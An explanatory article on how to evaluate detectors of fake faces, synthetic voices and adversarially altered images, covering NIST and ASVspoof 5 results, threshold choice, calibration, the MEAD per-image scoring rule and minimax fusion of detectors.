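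A scoring rule partly explains this. If a detector failed to process an image, NIST treated the image as a flagged attack with the highest possible score. Aware-001 failed to process 3.5% of the genuine faces. Any threshold that flags anything will flag those images, so the detector can get down to 1% false alarms only by flagging nothing, and then it misses every attack. The same rule helps it on type 4 attacks, because it also failed to process 14% of those images and NIST counted them as caught. In the impersonation task, iproov-000 had the lowest false alarm rate on type 1 attacks at 1% misses, 6.9%, but it failed to process 1.6% of genuine faces and so missed every attack at 1% false alarms. A bank whose app asks users to retake a failed selfie might find either detector more usable than the convenience-focused figures suggest.

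Which of the two type 4 results is better depends on how harmful a missed attack is compared with a false alarm, and on how rare attacks are. If a million people pass a camera and 1,000 of them are trying to hide their identity with a type 4 fake, switching from kasikornlabs-000 at 1% false alarms to aware-001 at 19.1% stops 610 more attackers but also flags about 181,000 more honest people. The switch is worthwhile only if a missed attack is at least 300 times as harmful as a false alarm, roughly. If one person in 100 were an attacker, a ratio of about 30 would be enough.

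A buyer should decide on the operating point before looking at the rankings, because aware-001 is the best detector for type 4 attacks at one operating point and catches none of them at another.

### Adding four detectors' scores

If different detectors catch different attacks, a defender may do better by running several. NIST tried the simplest form of fusion, adding the scores of four detectors and applying a threshold to the total. Each detector scored an image from −1 (certainly genuine) to +1 (certainly an attack).

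An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose all four detectors score genuine faces at about −0.9 each, for a total of −3.6. A mask that fools three of them also gets −0.9 from each of those three, but the fourth detects it and gives +0.9. The total is −1.8, far enough above the total for genuine faces for the system to flag the mask. One good detector can therefore be enough, provided the others don't often give genuine faces high scores.

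For impersonation, NIST combined cyberlink-002, idrnd-001, kakao-001 and stcon-001, each of which led on at least one type. At 1% false alarms, the combination missed 0.4% of type 1 attacks, while the best single detector missed 7%. Its miss rate was highest on type 4, at 10%. It missed 0.6% of type 7 attacks and no silicone masks or photos of either kind. Its average miss rate was 1.8%, lower than the 3.6% a defender would get by knowing the type of each attack in advance and using the best single detector for it.

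Fusion was less reliable in the hiding task, where NIST combined aware-001, cyberlink-002, kakao-001 and onfido-000. Misses on type 4 fell from 62% to 26%. But the combination missed 4% of type 5, while kakao-001 alone missed none. The combination also missed 15% of cropped photos, more than kakao-001 (12%) or onfido-000 (7%) alone. The other two detectors missed at least 90% of the cropped photos, and their scores lowered the combined score. Adding a detector that rarely catches an attack can therefore make the group worse at catching it.

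NIST presented fusion as a proof of concept, and there are several reasons to expect less from it in practice. NIST chose the four detectors because they had done well on these attack types, then measured the combination on the same types. A fairer test would choose the detectors using some types and measure the combination on others. Simply adding the scores also gives the most weight to the detector whose scores vary most, which may not be the most accurate one. The four impersonation detectors would take about 11 seconds per image if run one after another on NIST's test machine, or 3.7 seconds in parallel, and the buyer would have to license four products. No one tried to design a fake that would beat the combination.

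Still, the gain on impersonation is large. A bank that can afford a second detector should look for one that catches attacks the first one misses, even if its average performance is unimpressive.

### Why NIST hid the attack types

NIST did not tell developers which attacks it would use. Ngan and colleagues wanted to encourage detectors that work against unknown attacks and to discourage developers from tuning them to the test. They also note that real attackers don't disclose their methods. After seeing the results, the team named only the types that several developers detected well, which were photos, protective masks and silicone masks. They cite the sensitivity of the data but don't explain exactly why they withheld the other types. An obvious reason is that naming type 4 would tell fraudsters which fake gets past most of the software on the market.

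All nine types of attack, including the hidden ones, appear in public documents, so developers could have collected examples of any of them and built defences. The NIST results therefore measure how many known kinds of attack a detector's developer had prepared for without a list, rather than how well the detector copes with a new kind. Developers also received a report card after each detector finished the trials. A developer that submitted its two entries in sequence could have used the first card to improve the second entry, but would not have learned what the hidden types were.

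Because the attacks are kept secret, a bank that knows one only as "type 4" can't estimate how often it will face it, and so can't use the average-case criterion. The other two criteria may lead the bank to pay for protection against a fake that would never appear in its inputs, and it has no way to find out.

### Tests of unseen attacks since 2023

Testing detectors on unseen attacks requires control over what the detectors train on, and a 2025 competition did this on a large scale. *UniAttackData+* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 18,250 genuine videos and 679,097 forged ones, covering 14 physical attack types, such as prints and resin masks, and 40 digital ones, such as face swaps and wholly generated faces. Teams trained on relatively simple attacks and then faced more advanced ones. The organisers ranked them by the mean of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate,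 using a threshold set in the development phase so that nobody could adjust it to the new attacks.

Of 137 teams, 12 reached the final. The winner's mean error was 0.144% and the runner-up's was 0.178%, but five finalists had mean errors above 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. Good performance on more advanced attacks is evidently possible, but a buyer can't assume it even from a finalist.

The top results also need some qualification. The runner-up expanded its training data with faces from three image generators and with computer-rendered resin masks. That is a sensible way to build a general detector, but the more closely these imitations resemble the test attacks, the less the test measures performance on unseen attacks. The third-placed team, with a mean error of 0.53%, mapped the unlabelled test videos together with 13 faces it knew to be genuine, then accepted the 100 test items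 nearest to that group. A bank can't wait to compare thousands of selfies this way, because it has to judge each one as it arrives.

Smaller tests have also found low average errors on unseen types. *CPG-PAD* (2026) reports a detector that cut the mean of the two error rates from 3.03% to 1.02%, averaged over attack types it had not trained on. The gains were clearest on makeup, transparent masks, prints and coverings over the eyes. But when the researchers held misses to 1%, the detector flagged 6.65% of genuine faces. As with NIST's cropped photos, the way the attacker presented the fake also affected the result. In *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025), most existing detectors did worse when the attacker wore the mask on the back of the head than when it covered the face.

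Detectors can also fail on familiar attacks when the images come from a different source. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (2026) includes results for a detector called FoundPAD, which was trained on one of four public datasets of printed and replayed faces at a time. Its average error was 8.2% on the dataset it had trained on and 32.6% on the other three. The datasets contain broadly the same attacks but different people, cameras and lighting. A vendor's results on its own data may therefore overstate how well even a specialised detector handles the one attack it was built for.

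These comparisons all assume a fixed false-alarm rate, but lighting alone can change it. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial detectors whose vendors had set them to flag 1% of genuine users. The 634 volunteers took selfies on three models of phone, and a detector passed if it flagged fewer than 3% on every model. Seven of the nine passed in office lighting, four passed when an app took the picture without help from staff, and one passed in near darkness. In the worst case, one detector's false-alarm rate on one phone rose from 0% to 66%. The study included no attacks, so it didn't measure how lighting affects the miss rate. But a bank that chose a detector for its low miss rate "at 1% false alarms" might have to loosen the threshold for customers in dim rooms, and the detector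 would then miss more fakes than it did in testing.

The US Department of Homeland Security has since run a larger comparison of commercial products. It covered 12 passive detectors, which only inspect images, and 6 active ones, which ask the user to do something. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that an active detector from Identy.io had the best result, with no misses. Paravision (2026) says its own passive detector was the only one of that kind to meet all of the department's thresholds. Aware entered one detector of each kind. In Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*, the company says its active detector stopped every attack in classes A and B and its passive one stopped every attack in class C. Unless vendors disclose their training data, readers can't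 tell from a test of finished products whether a detector copes with new attacks or its makers had already collected the right fakes.

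## Synthetic voices: one threshold for attacks never seen in training

ASVspoof 5, a public challenge held in 2024, tested detectors of synthetic speech on unseen attacks. The organisers gave teams recordings of eight attacks for training and eight more for development, when teams compare versions of their detector and can set a threshold. They then ranked the detectors on 16 other attacks. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for all 53 teams.

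The genuine speech came from volunteers who had recorded audiobooks on their own equipment. Some attacks used text-to-speech programs to read text in the victim's voice, and others used voice converters to make one person's recording sound like someone else. For seven of the 16 attacks in the final test, contributors also altered the finished fakes to mislead a detector, a speaker-recognition system or both. The organisers compressed many of the recordings, genuine and fake, as a phone network or a website would. The final test had 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes.

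Teams could enter under two conditions. In the closed condition, they could train only on the organisers' recordings. In the open condition, they could also use other data and large pretrained speech models, as long as none of that material overlapped with the final test.

### Why the organisers separate the attacks

New voice generators appear so often that a detector only a few months old may fail against the latest ones, according to the paper on the challenge's database, *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026). If the same attacks appeared in training and in the final test, a detector could do well by memorising the quirks of particular programs, such as always setting the loudest point of a recording to the same level. The organisers evened out loudness, silences and length in the development and final test recordings so that detectors couldn't rely on such clues there.

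NIST hid its attack types from developers of face detectors but couldn't control what the detectors had been trained on. In ASVspoof 5's closed condition, the organisers knew which attacks were in each detector's training data.

Even so, half of the 16 final attacks are related to development attacks. Some are altered versions, and others use the same voice generator with different parts or training. Some attacks are therefore less "unseen" than others, but similarity to a development attack doesn't always help the detector, as the results below for a generator called YourTTS show.

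### Equal error rate

Speech researchers usually summarise a detector by its equal error rate (EER). They move the threshold until the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate, and report that shared value. Guessing gives 50%, and a rate above 50% means that the detector tends to find the fakes more genuine than the genuine speech. (ASVspoof papers call a rejected genuine recording a "miss" and an accepted fake a "false alarm", the reverse of the usage here.)

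The tester can find this threshold only by looking at the correct answers, which a bank doesn't have for tomorrow's calls. The EER also gives both errors equal weight. For these reasons the organisers ranked teams by a cost instead:

cost = miss rate + 1.9 × false-alarm rate.

The 1.9 comes from assuming that 5% of recordings are fake and that a missed fake is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, since 0.95 / (0.05 × 10) = 1.9. A detector that flags nothing has a cost of 1. The ranking used each detector's minimum cost, found by choosing the best threshold for the final test, so it too relied on the correct answers.

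### The results

The organisers' earlier summary, *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), reports an EER of 8.6% for the best entry in the closed condition, against 29.1% for the better of the two baseline detectors they supplied. In the open condition, the winner reached 2.6% and the next two teams 3.4%.

Performance varied widely between attacks. The next table gives the EERs of the two baselines, RawNet2 and AASIST, on some of the final attacks. The last column is for a program that only estimates how good speech sounds and was not trained to detect fakes.

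| Attack | RawNet2 | AASIST | Sound-quality estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A29: recent text-to-speech | 17.5% | 8.9% | 49.6% |
| A17: recent text-to-speech | 22.6% | 16.4% | 43.1% |
| A18: A17, altered | 57.6% | 50.0% | 9.2% |
| A23: a development attack, altered | 30.4% | 32.8% | 13.0% |
| A28: YourTTS | 39.4% | 32.1% | 56.0% |
| A19: spliced real speech | 63.8% | 60.0% | 13.1% |
| All 16 attacks pooled | 36.0% | 29.1% | 26.6% |

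AASIST had an EER of 1.2% on the version of YourTTS in the development set. On the final version, which was trained differently and used a different component to capture the speaker's voice, its EER was 32.1%. Compression explains only part of the increase, because the EER was still 23.2% on uncompressed recordings.

A19, the hardest attack for both the baselines and the better half of the closed entries, uses an old method that joins short pieces of the victim's real speech. In the open condition, A19 was among the easiest attacks and YourTTS was the hardest. A defender therefore can't call an attack "hard" without saying which detectors it is hard for.

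Altering the A17 fakes raised AASIST's EER from 16.4% to 50.0%, no better than guessing. The contributors had designed the alteration against AASIST, but it also worked on RawNet2. It made the fakes sound worse, so the quality estimator detected far more of them. Altering another attack had the opposite effect, cutting AASIST's EER from 78.9% to 33.7%. In the open condition, altered attacks were still harder to detect than the others overall, but by a much smaller margin.

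Encodec, which compresses audio with a neural network, hurt detection more than any other type of compression, both alone and after MP3. With Encodec, the best closed entry's minimum cost was 0.35, compared with 0.24 over the whole test. Among the better half of open entries, the median cost was 0.26 with Encodec and below 0.2 in the other conditions. One likely reason is that the network rebuilds the speech, leaving traces in genuine recordings that resemble those in fakes.

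### Does the overall winner also win on the hardest attack?

Of the two baselines, AASIST beats RawNet2 on the pooled attacks and on A19, while RawNet2 is slightly better on A23. Both do worse than guessing on A19, so that result is a poor reason to choose either. None of the top three closed entries led on every attack, and their order reversed between some attacks, such as A18 and A21. *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025) found a similar pattern among variants of one team's detector, where one variant had the lowest EER on three attacks and another on three different ones.

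The order changed more when the recordings came from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues asked the top five open teams to run their detectors on older datasets and on In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake clips of celebrities and politicians from the internet. Four agreed. On In-the-Wild, their order was the exact reverse of their order in the challenge:

| Team | Place in the challenge | EER on a sample of ASVspoof 5 | EER on In-the-Wild |
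|---|---|---|---|
| T36 | 2nd | 3.4% | 14.7% |
| T27 | 3rd | 3.3% | 13.4% |
| T23 | 4th | 4.2% | 10.2% |
| T43 | 5th | 4.3% | 6.9% |

An exact reversal of the four teams' ranking would happen by chance one time in 24, and T43 was the worst of the four on two older datasets, so the reversal isn't evidence that T43 is the best general detector. But a buyer who expected clips from social media would have chosen badly by following the challenge ranking.

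### Pooling the attacks or scoring each one

A tester can calculate one EER for all the fakes pooled together or a separate EER for each attack. The pooled EER depends on how many fakes of each kind the dataset contains. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (Kwok, Yip and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculated a separate EER for each of 164 voice generators and reported the highest as well as the average. Three detectors had average EERs between 8% and 11%, but their highest EERs, averaged over nine kinds of genuine speech, were between 64% and 87%. The same detector was best on both measures.

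Newer detectors show the same spread on ASVspoof 5. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports a pooled EER of 3.6%, with 0.5% on A29 and 7.7% on YourTTS. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) reports a pooled EER of 8.5%, but over 20% on two attacks, including YourTTS.

The vendor Neural Defend reports the lowest pooled figure so far, 0.14%, in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026). By then the final test recordings had long been public, so a low error on them is weaker evidence about unseen attacks than it was in 2024. *VoxENES 2026* (2026) tested eight detectors against recent generators that the challenge didn't include. The best detector had an EER of 29%, and five had EERs of at least 47%.

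Separate EERs are more informative than a pooled one, but they also make the detector look better than it would be in use. Each is calculated with the threshold reset to suit that attack, while a call centre has to use one threshold for every caller.

### One threshold and two attacks

Suppose a detector's scores for genuine speech follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Scores for a known attack, A, follow N(4,1), and scores for an unseen attack, B, follow N(2,1).

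The developer has examples only of A, so the equal-error threshold is 2, halfway between 0 and 4. At that threshold, the detector flags 2.3% of genuine speech and misses 2.3% of A. But B's scores are centred on 2, so the detector misses half of B. A call centre would get B's EER of 15.9% only by moving the threshold to 1.

| Threshold | How the developer chose it | False alarms | A missed | B missed |
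|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | EER on A | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 1.68 | Pooled EER, 90% A and 10% B | 4.7% | 1.0% | 37% |
| 1.22 | Pooled EER, half A and half B | 11.1% | 0.3% | 22% |
| 1 | EER on B | 15.9% | 0.1% | 15.9% |

In the second row, the detector accepts more than a third of B fakes as real, although the pooled EER is only 4.7%. Raising B's share of the fakes from 10% to 50% increases the pooled EER to 11.1%, with no change to the detector.

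Improving detection of A can increase misses of B. Suppose the developer improves the detector so that A's scores move up to N(6,1), while the scores for genuine speech and B stay the same. The equal-error threshold rises to 3. False alarms and misses of A both fall to 0.1%, but misses of B rise from 50% to 84%. The new detector separates B from genuine speech as well as the old one did, so all of the extra misses come from resetting the threshold.

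### When a threshold moves to new recordings

In the example only the attack changes, but genuine speech can change too. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) took a detector with an EER of 0.21% on the ASVspoof 2019 data, fixed its threshold on that data, and ran it on In-the-Wild. It missed 0.3% of the fakes but flagged 78.7% of the genuine speech as fake. That failure can't be seen from its EER on In-the-Wild, which was 11.2%. With the same threshold, the detector flagged 33.9% of the genuine speech in a sample from another ASVspoof dataset, where its EER was 7.9%.

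A bank could find this kind of failure before launch by running the detector on its own callers, without any fakes, but it can't find the failure on attack B that way.

Zhou and Wang prove that rescaling the scores cannot change the EER if it keeps them in the same order, because every threshold on the old scale has a counterpart on the new one that flags the same recordings. Rescaling can only help the defender pick a better threshold. The best method they tried treated the most suspicious quarter of the new recordings as fake and the least suspicious quarter as genuine. On In-the-Wild, it cut false alarms from 78.7% to 47.3%. On the other dataset, 96% of the recordings were fake, so even the least suspicious quarter was mostly fakes, and the adjusted detector accepted every recording.

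### Calibration

A score is calibrated if each value stands for a fixed strength of evidence. This strength is usually measured by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a score occurs among fakes than among genuine recordings. With calibrated scores, a defender can set the threshold in advance from the expected share of fakes and how serious missed fakes and false alarms are. Under the challenge's assumptions, a detector should flag a recording when the ratio exceeds 1.9.

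The organisers encouraged teams to submit calibrated scores but didn't require it. They also calculated each detector's cost at this preset threshold, and the order changed considerably. Here are the top three entries in each condition:

| Entry | EER | Minimum cost | Cost at the preset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, 1st (T32) | 8.6% | 0.244 | 0.996 |
| Closed, 2nd (T47) | 9.2% | 0.266 | 0.338 |
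| Closed, 3rd (T24) | 10.4% | 0.298 | 0.298 |
| Open, 1st (T45) | 2.6% | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| Open, 2nd (T36) | 3.4% | 0.094 | 1.000 |
| Open, 3rd (T27) | 3.4% | 0.094 | 0.138 |

In each condition, the third-placed entry performed best at the preset threshold. The winner of the open condition flagged nothing, because its scores ran from 0 to 1, like probabilities, and the preset threshold lay outside that range. Of the 34 open entries, 15 did no better than a detector that flags nothing.

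Much of this is easy to fix. When Wang and colleagues applied a standard probability-to-log-odds formula to the winner's scores, its costs at preset thresholds fell sharply. Fusing detectors can cause the same problem. *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (Rohdin, Zhang and colleagues) reports a preset-threshold cost of 0.11 on the development attacks for the team's best single open detector. Rescaling its scores and averaging them with another detector's lowered the EER from 3.3% to 3.0% but raised that cost to 1.

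The well-calibrated entries are evidence that a threshold can transfer to unseen attacks. With the preset threshold, T24's detection cost barely rose and T27's rose by about half. But these figures pool all 16 attacks, so they don't show that the threshold suited each one.

Calibration also depends on which attacks the developer uses. In the bell-curve example, a score of 2 occurs equally often in genuine speech and in attack A, so a developer who calibrates on A will treat that score as no evidence either way. But the same score is 7.4 times as common in attack B as in genuine speech. No single conversion is right for both attacks, and the correct conversion for a mixture of the two depends on how often each occurs.

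### The threshold as a form of specialisation

A developer can train a detector on dozens of attacks and still specialise it to one by using only that attack to set the threshold. If two call centres bought the same product but used different thresholds, one could stop half of attack B and the other 84%. A buyer should therefore ask how the vendor chose the threshold as well as what the training data contained.

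Setting the threshold from the false-alarm rate on the call centre's own genuine calls avoids tuning it to any attack, but doesn't make the detector good at catching unseen attacks. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the example's detector misses 4.7% of A and 63% of B. To estimate the miss rate for an unseen attack, a tester can leave a known attack out of both training and threshold-setting, then measure how often the detector misses it at the threshold the call centre will use.

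The specialised threshold may still be the better choice. Suppose a call centre has 100,000 genuine callers and 100 attackers using B. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 stops about 34 more attackers but flags about 13,600 more genuine callers, or 400 for each extra attacker stopped. The call centre should leave the threshold at 2 unless a successful fake does at least 400 times as much harm as a false alarm, or attackers using B are more common than in this example.

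## Altered images: scoring a detector on many attacks at once

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, mislabels it. The change can be so small that a person still sees a ship while the classifier labels it a truck. Someone could use such an image to get a banned picture past a website's automatic screening. One defence is a detector that flags altered images.

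Software can quickly turn one picture into a dozen adversarial examples, each made by a different method. If the attacker can submit them all, only one has to get through. A tester can therefore run the detector on every version and check whether it catches them all.

### How attackers alter an image

Most of these attacks adjust the image's pixels, in a single step or many small ones, to raise a number called the attacker's objective while keeping the change under a cap. The usual objective is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, so it rises as that probability falls.

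Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, tested detectors against three further objectives. Two of them, the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Fisher-Rao distance, measure how far the classifier's probabilities have moved from those it gave the original image. The third, Gini impurity, measures how undecided the classifier is. If *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible labels, then

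Gini objective = 1 − √(*q*₁² + *q*₂² + …).

The Gini objective is 0 when the classifier gives one label all the probability and 0.68 when it gives ten labels equal probability. An attack with the usual objective tends to push an image far into the region of a wrong label, while a Gini attack tends to leave it near the border between labels.

A detector trained on one objective can do badly on another. In a small demonstration, Granese and colleagues drew 600 random points from two clusters, trained a classifier to tell the clusters apart, and attacked it with both objectives. They then trained detectors on one kind of attack or both:

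| Detector trained on | Accuracy, usual objective | Accuracy, Gini objective |
|---|---|---|
| Usual objective | 71% | 62% |
| Gini objective | 63% | 87% |
| Both | 66.3% | 79.8% |

If the two attacks are equally common, the Gini specialist has the best average, 75% against 73% for the general detector. The general detector has the highest worst-case score, 66.3% against 63%, and the smallest maximum regret, 7.2 points against 8. The test set came from only 180 points, so gaps this small mean little. The Gini specialist's 24-point drop on the usual objective is less likely to be noise.

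### The per-image rule

MEAD is the name of both the paper and its scoring method. The tester attacks each image in several ways, discards the versions that fail to fool the classifier, and runs the detector on the rest. The image counts as detected only if the detector flags every remaining version. False alarms on unaltered images count as usual.

In effect, each image gets the score of its least suspicious successful version. MEAD's AUROC is the chance that this lowest score is higher than that of a random unaltered image.

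Suppose a tester attacks ten images in two ways and the detector catches each attack on eight of them. The average detection rate and the rate for the worst attack type are both 80%. If the detector misses both attacks on the same two images, the MEAD rate is also 80%. If it misses the first attack on two images and the second on two others, it catches both attacks on only six images, and the MEAD rate is 60%.

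If every attack fools the classifier on every image in a fixed set, the MEAD rate can't exceed the detection rate for the attack the detector catches least often, or fall below 100% minus the sum of the miss rates. With 12 attacks that each have a 5% miss rate, the MEAD rate could be anywhere from 40% to 95%, and it would be 54% if the misses were independent. A defender therefore can't work out from separate miss rates, however carefully measured, how well a detector will do when the attacker can use all the attacks.

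The average score and the score on the worst attack type both suit an attacker who chooses a method without regard to the picture. MEAD suits an attacker who can submit every version of a picture, or who knows which version will pass. Granese and colleagues assume that attackers don't know the detector, so they probably have the first of these in mind. If a website closes an account after one flagged upload, few attackers will manage to submit every version, and MEAD will overstate the risk.

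### Five detectors, four objectives

Granese and colleagues tested five detectors on two sets of images, CIFAR-10 (small colour photos of ten kinds of object) and MNIST (handwritten digits). Three of the detectors had trained on examples of a single attack:

- NSS checks whether an image has the statistical regularities of natural scenes.
- LID looks at how the classifier's internal responses to an image are spread around those for other images.
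- KD-BU estimates how unusual those responses are and how uncertain the classifier is.

The other two detectors had been given only unaltered images. Feature squeezing simplifies the image, for example by reducing the number of colours, and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. MagNet tries to reconstruct the image and measures how much the reconstruction differs from the original.

The researchers sorted the attacks into four groups. Three groups limit how much the pixels can change, each using a different measure: the total change (L1), the straight-line distance between the original and altered images (L2) or the largest change to any one pixel (L∞). The fourth group has one attack, which rotates and shifts the picture. The next table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10, averaged over the four groups with equal weight.

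| Detector | Usual objective | Mean of four objectives | Worst single objective | MEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 79.0% | 76.5% | 67.0% | 66.4% |
| LID | 76.8% | 78.8% | 76.8% | 64.0% |
| NSS | 75.4% | 74.8% | 73.8% | 71.8% |
| KD-BU | 68.0% | 67.9% | 66.0% | 53.0% |
| MagNet | 65.3% | 65.2% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Someone who tested detectors only on the usual objective would choose feature squeezing. Someone who compared their average or worst results across the four objectives would choose LID. Under MEAD, NSS ranks first and LID falls to fourth.

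On MNIST, the detectors ranked in the same order under both scoring rules. MagNet came first, with 93.6% under the usual objective and 93.4% under MEAD, followed by NSS, LID, feature squeezing and KD-BU. MagNet came last on CIFAR-10 under the usual objective, so the type of image affected the ranking at least as much as the scoring rule did.

None of the five detectors would be much use on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who could submit every version. NSS had to flag 66% of the unaltered images to catch 95% of the attacked ones by MEAD's rule, and the other four did worse.

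### Where the reversal comes from

Feature squeezing falls from first place mostly because of the Gini objective. Against Gini attacks alone it scores 67.0%, almost as low as its MEAD score, while NSS scores 73.8%. A tester who added Gini attacks and reported each detector's score on its worst objective would have ranked NSS above feature squeezing even without the per-image rule. Granese and colleagues suggest that detectors trained only on unaltered images easily mistake images near the border between labels for natural ones.

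The per-image rule matters much more for LID. With an L1 cap of 30, LID's AUROC is at least 75.5% against each objective but only 56.4% against all four together, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Different objectives evidently evade LID on different images, and neither the average AUROC across objectives nor the lowest one would show this.

LID's scores should be read with some caution, however. With an L1 cap of 40, its AUROC is between 83.8% and 93.3% for the four objectives separately. Given how often each attack fooled the classifier, the joint figure should be at least 61%, even if LID never missed two attacks on the same image, but the paper reports 54.9%. The mismatch may arise because the paper's formula counts an image as detected only if every attack fooled the classifier, while the procedure described in the text discards failed attacks.

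NSS's first place also depends on how the attacks are grouped. The rotation attack is one of 24 combinations of attack method and cap, but it makes up a quarter of the final score because it forms a group of its own. NSS scores 88.5% on it and feature squeezing 62.7%. Without that group, feature squeezing leads under MEAD by 67.7% to 66.3%, and if all 24 combinations count equally, feature squeezing leads by 69.0% to 66.7%.

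The worst-case criterion would favour feature squeezing too. Its lowest MEAD score across the 24 combinations is 46.5%, compared with 9.4% for NSS. MEAD applies a worst-case rule to each image within a combination and then averages the results, so the tester still has to decide how much weight to give each combination. The scores also depend on how many attacks each combination pools. Most of the L1 and L2 combinations pool four, while the L∞ ones pool 12 or 13, which gives the detector more chances to fail.

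Raising the L1 cap from 5 to 40 increased the share of images on which the usual objective fooled the classifier from 45% to 95%. It also made the changes easier for NSS to detect, raising its AUROC against that objective from 49.9% to 83.5%.

### Why a score can rise when attacks are added

Adding an attack can't raise a detector's score on a fixed set of images, because the detector must catch one more version of each image. Yet some MEAD scores are higher than the scores for a single objective. With an L1 cap of 40, feature squeezing scores 71.4% against Gini attacks alone and 74.6% against all four objectives.

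This happens because the two tests score different sets of images. An image is scored only if at least one attack on it fools the classifier. With that cap, the Gini attack fooled the classifier on about 70% of images and the usual attack on 95%, so many images counted under MEAD but not in the test of Gini attacks alone. Feature squeezing detects the usual attack very well, with an AUROC of 99.0%.

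Suppose the Gini attack fools the classifier on 70 of 100 images, and the detector catches 35 of those, or 50%. The tester then adds the usual attack, which the detector always catches. This attack fools the classifier on the same 70 images and 25 more. The detector still fails on 35 images, but its score rises to 60 out of 95, or 63%.

A tester can avoid this by dividing by all the images attacked. In the example, the attacker fools the classifier and avoids the detector on 35 of 100 images, both before and after the addition. Adding attacks can raise this figure but never lower it. The figure is also closer to what matters to the website, since an altered image that the classifier still labels correctly does little harm.

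### Minimax fusion

If different attacks get past different detectors, a defender could combine several detectors. NIST did this for fake faces by adding up their scores. In *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*, Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024) instead derived a rule that sets new weights for each image and needs no further training data.

Suppose detector *k* gives a probability *pₖ* that the image has been altered, and the fused detector has to give a single probability *q*. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far *q* is from *pₖ*:

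*D*(*pₖ*, *q*) = *pₖ*·log(*pₖ*/*q*) + (1 − *pₖ*)·log((1 − *pₖ*)/(1 − *q*)).

The divergence is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. The rule, called minimax because it minimises a maximum, is to choose the *q* that makes the largest of these divergences as small as possible.

The derivation starts with a slightly different aim, minimising the largest cross-entropy between *q* and any detector's output. Cross-entropy is the divergence plus a term that depends only on *pₖ*, so the largest cross-entropy can't exceed the largest divergence plus the largest value of that term. Since *q* doesn't affect the term, minimising the largest divergence minimises an upper bound on the largest cross-entropy.

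The next step replaces the largest divergence with the largest weighted average of the divergences:

largest *D*(*pₖ*, *q*) = the maximum, over all weights *wₖ* that add up to 1, of Σ *wₖ*·*D*(*pₖ*, *q*).

The two are equal because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it, and putting all the weight on that value makes the average equal to it. The problem is then a game in which one player chooses *q* to make the average small and the other chooses weights to make it large. The average is linear in the weights and convex in *q*, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem the value of the game is the same whichever player moves first.

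Let the player with the weights move first. For any fixed weights,

Σ *wₖ*·*D*(*pₖ*, *q*) = *I* + *D*(*p̄*, *q*),

where *p̄* = Σ *wₖ*·*pₖ* is the weighted average of the detectors' outputs. *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much a yes-or-no answer drawn from one of the detectors would reveal about which detector it came from. The last term is zero when *q* equals *p̄*, so the best reply is always the weighted average. It remains to find the weights that make *I* largest, and a standard algorithm from communications theory, Blahut-Arimoto, does this.

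### Only the highest and lowest outputs matter

The result is much simpler than the derivation suggests because these detectors answer a yes-or-no question. For a fixed *q*, the divergence is smallest when *pₖ* equals *q* and increases as *pₖ* moves away in either direction. The largest divergence therefore belongs to the detector with the highest or lowest output, and the others have no effect on the result.

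If the lowest output is *a* and the highest is *b*, the best *q* makes the two divergences equal. Solving for it gives

log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = (*H*(*a*) − *H*(*b*)) / (*b* − *a*),

where *H*(*p*) = −*p*·log *p* − (1 − *p*)·log(1 − *p*) is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain an output is. If all the detectors agree, *q* is simply their common output. Here are some examples with four detectors:

| Detectors' outputs | Plain average | Minimax fusion |
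|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.99, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

In the second row, one specialised detector recognises an attack that the other three miss. The minimax output rises from 0.1 to 0.5, while the plain average rises only to 0.3. A threshold of 0.4 would therefore catch this attack with minimax fusion but not with the average.

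The drawback appears in the last row, where three detectors give fairly high outputs, indicating that the image is altered, but a single low output holds the result at 0.5. The fused detector can't distinguish this image from one on which three detectors found nothing and the fourth raised a false alarm. If unaltered images often cause one false alarm among the four, the defender will have to set the threshold above 0.5 and will then miss both kinds of attack.

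Extreme outputs also have more influence than moderate ones, as the third row shows. This is reasonable if the detectors are well calibrated, but if one regularly gives 0.99 or 0.01 on weak evidence, it will often determine the result by itself. Adding detectors can only widen the gap between the highest and lowest outputs, so a large pool may often give answers near 0.5.

The upper bound in the derivation also changes the answers. With yes-or-no outputs, the exact solution to the original cross-entropy problem is simply the value between the lowest and highest outputs that is closest to 0.5, although Granese and colleagues call the problem computationally intractable. For outputs of 0.6 and 0.9, the exact solution is 0.6, while the published rule gives 0.76.

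### What the guarantee covers

Granese and colleagues describe the fused detector as optimal when at least one detector in the pool is effective against each attack. However, the rule minimises the largest disagreement with the detectors' outputs, and low disagreement doesn't imply a low miss rate.
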